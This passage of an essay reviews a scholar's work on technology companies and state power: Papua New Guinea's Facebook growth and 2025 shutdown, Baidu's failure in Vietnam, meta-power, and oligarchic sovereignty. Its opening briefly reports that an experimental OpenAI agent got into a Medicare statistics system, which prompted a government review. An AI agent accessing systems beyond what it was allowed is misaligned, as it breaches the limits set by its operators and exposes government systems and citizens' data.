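Albanese also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review that the government had ordered after an experimental OpenAI agent got into a Medicare statistics system. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) describes proposals to train agency staff in AI and to have Australia's AI Safety Institute consider what capacity it needs for research and evaluation. The government had announced the institute in November 2025. The accounts of these decisions don't connect them to Logan's brief.

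The announced duties apply to companies, so they would not require an intelligence agency to test a tool's accuracy or record how an analyst used it. They could still help an agency that buys the same models, particularly by speeding up notice of incidents. The OpenAI agent entered the Medicare system on 18 June, and the company told the government through a public mailbox on 10 September.

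## The internet, technology companies and state power

Well before LLMs arrived, Logan was studying what happens to a state when foreign companies run systems that it and its citizens depend on. An early case was Papua New Guinea, Australia's nearest neighbour, which has far less money and expertise than Australia to deal with such companies.

### Phones and protest in Papua New Guinea

In mid-2007 Papua New Guinea had about four telephone connections for every hundred people, and most rural areas had none. The government opened the market to competition that year. Digicel, an Irish company, arrived soon afterwards, and prices fell quickly. By 2011 about 35 per cent of people had a mobile phone, up from 1 per cent in 2005, though only about 2 per cent used the internet.

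In *Rausim! Digital Politics in Papua New Guinea* ("rausim" is Tok Pisin for "throw out"), Logan (2012) asks whether phones and the internet could help the country get round its weak institutions and corruption, would make these problems worse, or would change little. Logan wrote it after thousands of people protested in a Port Moresby stadium over the Easter weekend of 2012, when Peter O'Neill and Michael Somare both claimed to be prime minister. The organisers had made significant use of social media, well-known bloggers spoke to the crowd, and commentators predicted a "PNG Spring" like the Arab uprisings of the year before.

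Logan had little local research to draw on, so the paper relies mostly on figures for phone and internet use, observation of Papua New Guinean blogs and studies of other countries. This makes it a better guide to what might happen than to what had happened. Its best local example dates from 2010, when bloggers circulated a leaked inquiry report that implicated senior politicians in corruption. The government served the main internet provider with a writ ordering it to block the blogs, but the attempt failed. Newspapers covered the story only after it had appeared online.

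Logan doubts that exposing corruption is enough to reduce it. If prosecutors and courts do nothing, people learn more about both the theft and the government's failure to stop it. They may also disagree about what counts as corruption, because an official who shares public money with his clan can look generous to its members.

Michelle Rooney, then a doctoral student at ANU, summarised an earlier version of the paper in Devpolicy's *Can social media transform Papua New Guinea?* (2012). According to Rooney, Logan found that social media helped people organise protests and helped civil society (groups outside government, such as unions and anti-corruption campaigns) take part in politics. Logan also saw the small number of users, political apathy and a "fragmented political identity" as limits on these effects.

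In the later version, Logan explains why fragmentation matters. In Egypt and Tunisia, many opponents of the government were afraid to protest until they knew others would join them, and social media let them find out. Papua New Guinea's governments had rarely repressed protests, so fear was not the main obstacle. The country has more than 700 languages and few roads between its regions, and people who don't think of themselves as one public have less reason to join the same protest. Logan found the bloggers friendly to one another and committed to civil society, but internet users then were mostly young, educated people in towns.

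Two local writers, the blogger Martyn Namorong and the journalist Alexander Rheeney, thought the small number of users was misleading because educated people in the towns stay in close touch with relatives in the villages, so news from Facebook reaches many more people than its members. The Easter protest fits both views. Membership of the Facebook forum Sharp Talk rose from between 3,000 and 4,000 to more than 6,000 during the crisis, but unions, student associations and anti-corruption groups had also met in person to plan the protest.

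### The Facebook shutdown of 2025

Facebook had close to 140,000 members in Papua New Guinea in 2012. By March 2025 it had between 1.4 and 1.6 million, according to Devpolicy's *Silenced nation* (2025), or about one person in seven. The limit Logan saw in user numbers has therefore weakened a great deal, although 44 per cent of the users were in Port Moresby. Logan also cited an estimate that about half the population might have mobile internet access by 2017, which now looks much too high.

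On 25 March 2025, Papua New Guinea's government blocked Facebook nationwide for a day without notice. No government had shut down any form of media there since independence in 1975. The police commissioner said that terrorists were using Facebook to plan attacks on critical infrastructure, but police had made no arrests when Devpolicy published its article three days later. The police minister instead praised a successful test of technology against the misuse of social media. The communications regulator said that no one had consulted it. The shutdown coincided with Prime Minister James Marape's court testimony about illegal payments to a law firm, and some users suspected that the government wanted to avoid scrutiny.

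Michael Kabuni, Natasha Turia and Jope Tarai, who wrote the article, surveyed 145 people online and found that about 85 per cent were dissatisfied with the official explanations. They recruited mostly students and professionals and don't claim the sample is representative. The survey is more useful as evidence of how little even well-educated people knew about the Counter-Terrorism Act 2024, the law officials cited. About 89 per cent of respondents had neither seen the Act nor understood what it counts as terrorism.

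Papua New Guinea's government couldn't keep a leaked report off a few blogs in 2010, but in 2025 it could cut off a platform with more than a million users. This is probably because most people now reach the internet through a handful of mobile companies, whose cooperation is enough for a shutdown. The growth that Logan described gave citizens a new way to organise and the state a new means of control. The shutdown also casts some doubt on Logan's view that Papua New Guineans have little to fear when they protest. One survey respondent said the night of the shutdown was the first time they had felt scared of the government, though students still held forums to oppose the shutdown.

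Logan wrote about the country again in 2018 in "Access all areas?", a short article on telecommunications and human rights with Miranda Forsyth, a legal scholar at ANU. That year the communications minister had proposed closing Facebook for a month to study fake accounts, but the government didn't do it. Such a closure would affect more than political speech. About 13 per cent of those surveyed in 2025 used Facebook for business, and as early as 2012 women were using a forum with more than 6,000 members to ask for help with violence at home.

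### Baidu's failure in Vietnam

In 2022 the Australian company Telstra bought Digicel's Pacific business, mostly with Australian government money. Many observers thought the government was paying to keep the network out of Chinese hands. In *The Geopolitics of Tech* (2015), Logan had examined whether Chinese internet companies' relationship with the Chinese state affects their expansion abroad.

Logan studied Baidu, which runs China's largest search engine. Baidu has to censor its results to stay in business in China, but it is a private company, and Logan found no sign in its financial statements or Chinese loan documents that state money was behind its expansion. Vietnam looked like a natural market because it traded heavily with China and its one-party government also wanted to control information online. Baidu entered Vietnam in 2011 and launched a social network and a music player there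 in 2012. By mid-2014 it had largely withdrawn without introducing its search engine.

Logan traced the history of these products and interviewed people in Vietnam's technology community, many of whom were afraid to be named. She also collected every article from 2012 that mentioned Baidu in eleven Vietnamese news outlets. Of the 23 articles, 18 were mainly about the company, and 15 of those were negative. All 15 appeared between late June and late August, just as Baidu launched its social network and after China had begun deep-water drilling in disputed parts of the South China Sea. The negative articles linked Baidu to Chinese censorship and territorial claims. Logan's interviews suggested that what the articles said about the company's practices was false. The managing director of the newspaper *Thanh Nien*, who wrote all of its hostile stories, told Logan that readers liked to share them.

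Logan concludes that Baidu was "bordered", meaning that people saw the Chinese state in the company even outside China's borders. The 18 articles are good evidence that parts of the press treated Baidu this way, but weaker evidence that this is why it failed, because they can't show why people chose other products. Baidu also had strong competitors. About 71 per cent of Vietnamese internet users were on Facebook, despite an unofficial ban. Chinese games dominated Vietnam's games market in the same period, so consumers did not reject everything Chinese. They may have cared more about who ran a search engine or a social network, where they would reveal what they were thinking.

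The case also complicates Logan's later claim that authoritarian states gain an advantage from private firms' compliance. Baidu's compliance at home seems to have made it less trusted abroad, where it might have gathered data useful for foreign intelligence.

ANU also lists a 2018 study of Baidu in Thailand by Logan and two colleagues. Thailand is a useful comparison because it has no territorial dispute with China in the South China Sea. If Baidu struggled there too, anger over the islands could not fully explain its difficulties.

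### Companies as stand-ins for their governments

Logan applied the idea to other companies in articles for *The Interpreter*, the Lowy Institute's online magazine. In early 2015 the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, described the "Great Cannon", a Chinese government tool that redirects internet traffic to overwhelm websites. Its targets included sites hosting material censored in China. The tool worked partly by inserting malicious code into connections to Baidu. The company said it had not known about this. In *Beijing's Great Cannon exposes vulnerable Chinese tech firms*, Logan argues that close links to the state limit the soft power China can gain from such companies.

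An article from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, raises the more hopeful possibility that companies with customers in many countries may come to think of themselves as global rather than Chinese. But Baidu earned most of its revenue in China, so it could not easily have acted on that view if Beijing objected.

In August 2019, Facebook and Twitter removed almost 1,000 accounts that appeared to be spreading a pro-Beijing message about the protests in Hong Kong. Logan called the removal of fake accounts "digital-security theatre", arguing that the companies were protecting their brands and advertising business rather than shielding audiences from foreign interference. Even so, she thought that acting against Chinese government accounts on an issue so important to Beijing made the companies international actors. Twitter, which was unlikely ever to enter China, also banned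 advertising by state-owned media, but Facebook, which drew about 10 per cent of its advertising revenue from China, did not. This suggests that commercial interests mattered more to the companies than American foreign policy.

Logan's column for the magazine, *Digital Asia links*, consisted mostly of short news items with an occasional judgement. In November 2017 Logan wrote that a Facebook experiment in Cambodia, which separated personal posts from other material, appeared to have reduced traffic to news outlets, political parties and small campaign groups. A design decision by an American company could thus affect Cambodian politics. Larger Asian states, meanwhile, were writing rules that might bind the same company. Logan thought a draft law in Vietnam would probably force foreign companies to store Vietnamese data in the country, and Indonesia was drafting rules that would make them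 open a local office, filter content and give the government access to their data.

### Meta-power and responsibility

"The Meta-Power of Technology", a 2018 book chapter by Logan and the political economist J. P. Singh, takes its title from a concept Singh had developed earlier. Meta-power changes who the actors are and what they want, whereas bargaining power helps an actor get what it wants under existing rules.

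In 2020 the Australian government proposed a law to make Facebook and Google pay publishers for news. In February 2021 Facebook blocked news for Australian users for about a week, then restored it after the government agreed to amend the law. This was bargaining power, because both sides knew what they wanted and Facebook got better terms by withholding something valuable.

Meta-power had been at work for years before that, as Australians got used to finding news on Facebook. Publishers began to write with Facebook's users in mind and came to want payment from the company, which had not existed twenty years earlier. Ministers found themselves negotiating media policy with it. Facebook did not have to defeat anyone, or even intend these changes, for them to happen.

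Meta-power is hard to test for the same reason. Publishers had also lost classified advertising to other websites, so they might have wanted new revenue even if Facebook had never carried news. To attribute the change to one technology, a researcher would need good evidence of what the publishers wanted beforehand and what else had changed.

It is also hard to hold anyone responsible for effects that nobody intended. Logan discussed new technologies with Erskine in "Questions of Agency, Responsibility and Luck", a conversation published in 2019. Erskine has long argued that organisations such as states can have moral duties separate from those of their members. On that view, a company could be responsible for a design change even if no single employee was.

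Luck makes it harder to judge how much blame a company deserves. Suppose two companies make the same change with the same care. The first company's change does no harm, but the second's helps spread a rumour that starts a riot. Most people would blame the second company more, although it behaved no worse. Philosophers call this the problem of moral luck.

### *Oligarchic sovereignty*

*Oligarchic sovereignty* (Atal, Taggart and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of six signed essays by seven scholars on whether the founders of large technology companies are becoming rulers of a kind. The scholars disagree with one another, and Logan wrote one of the essays. Maha Rafi Atal's introduction describes oligarchs who claim the authority to govern others without outside interference. They try to escape the state but also use it to gain this authority. Atal's examples include Elon Musk's plan for a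 company town around SpaceX's operations in Texas that would appoint its own environmental regulators. Many founders can pursue such projects even at the expense of profit, because their companies have two classes of shares, which keep the founders in control.

Logan is less interested in the oligarchs' beliefs, and calls their political vision "unevenly held and chaotically implemented". Her essay starts from theories of how modern states formed. Rulers who were good at collecting revenue could pay for armies and public services, which strengthened their claim to authority. Large technology companies weaken this connection between revenue and authority by shifting profits to places where they pay less tax. An international agreement finalised in 2021 was meant to limit the practice, but the Trump administration withdrew from it in early 2025.

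The companies' wealth comes from what the legal scholar Julie Cohen calls informational capitalism, in which firms collect data about people's lives and treat it as capital. Logan argues that this has political effects "by accident if not always explicitly by design", a claim close to the idea of meta-power. If citizens rely on a platform every day, the company can mobilise them against a regulation or threaten to leave, as Facebook did in Australia.

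Cloud computing is Logan's main example. Governments run public services on servers owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which dominate the world market. Indonesia has moved its entire immigration service to Amazon's cloud, and the Philippine police have moved their licensing services there. European governments have so far failed to build alternatives, partly because many European firms prefer the American providers.

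Logan adds that the providers collect data as capital while serving governments. This is the weakest step in the essay, because storing a government's records does not automatically entitle a provider to read or reuse them, and contracts and encryption can prevent it. States' dependence on providers is a stronger argument. Alina Utrata, another contributor, points out that a company can switch off a system that a state relies on without persuading any official. As an example, she writes that Musk disabled Starlink satellite access in Ukraine in 2022 to thwart a planned counteroffensive.

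In another of the essays, Jack Taggart and Seth Schindler give good reasons to think that states are still in charge. They argue that rivalry between the United States and China has made technology companies more dependent on governments. Apple tried to stay neutral and moved parts of its supply chain to India and Vietnam, but the Trump administration reprimanded it for not moving them to the United States. Intel sought government subsidies to revive its business.

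Other essays in the collection support them. Erin Lockwood notes that Musk left his government post in May 2025 after a public feud with Trump. Daniel Drezner finds that eight of the ten largest economies of 1980 were still in the top ten in 2025, but none of the ten most valuable companies were.

This is a convincing reply to the idea that founders are becoming independent sovereigns. It is much less damaging to Logan's essay, which is mainly about what the companies' closeness to the American government means for other states, including allies. If Washington can control Amazon, Indonesia's immigration service depends on a foreign government as well as a foreign company. Starlink gained a market in the Gambia because the American government helped it. Lockwood describes how the US ambassador pressed the Gambia to license the service while the country faced possible cuts in American aid.

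Smaller states can still refuse foreign services. Cameroon, Namibia and South Africa all restricted Starlink in 2024. But blocking a foreign service is easier than replacing it. Papua New Guinea's government could turn Facebook off for a day, but it had no comparable service to offer Facebook's users.
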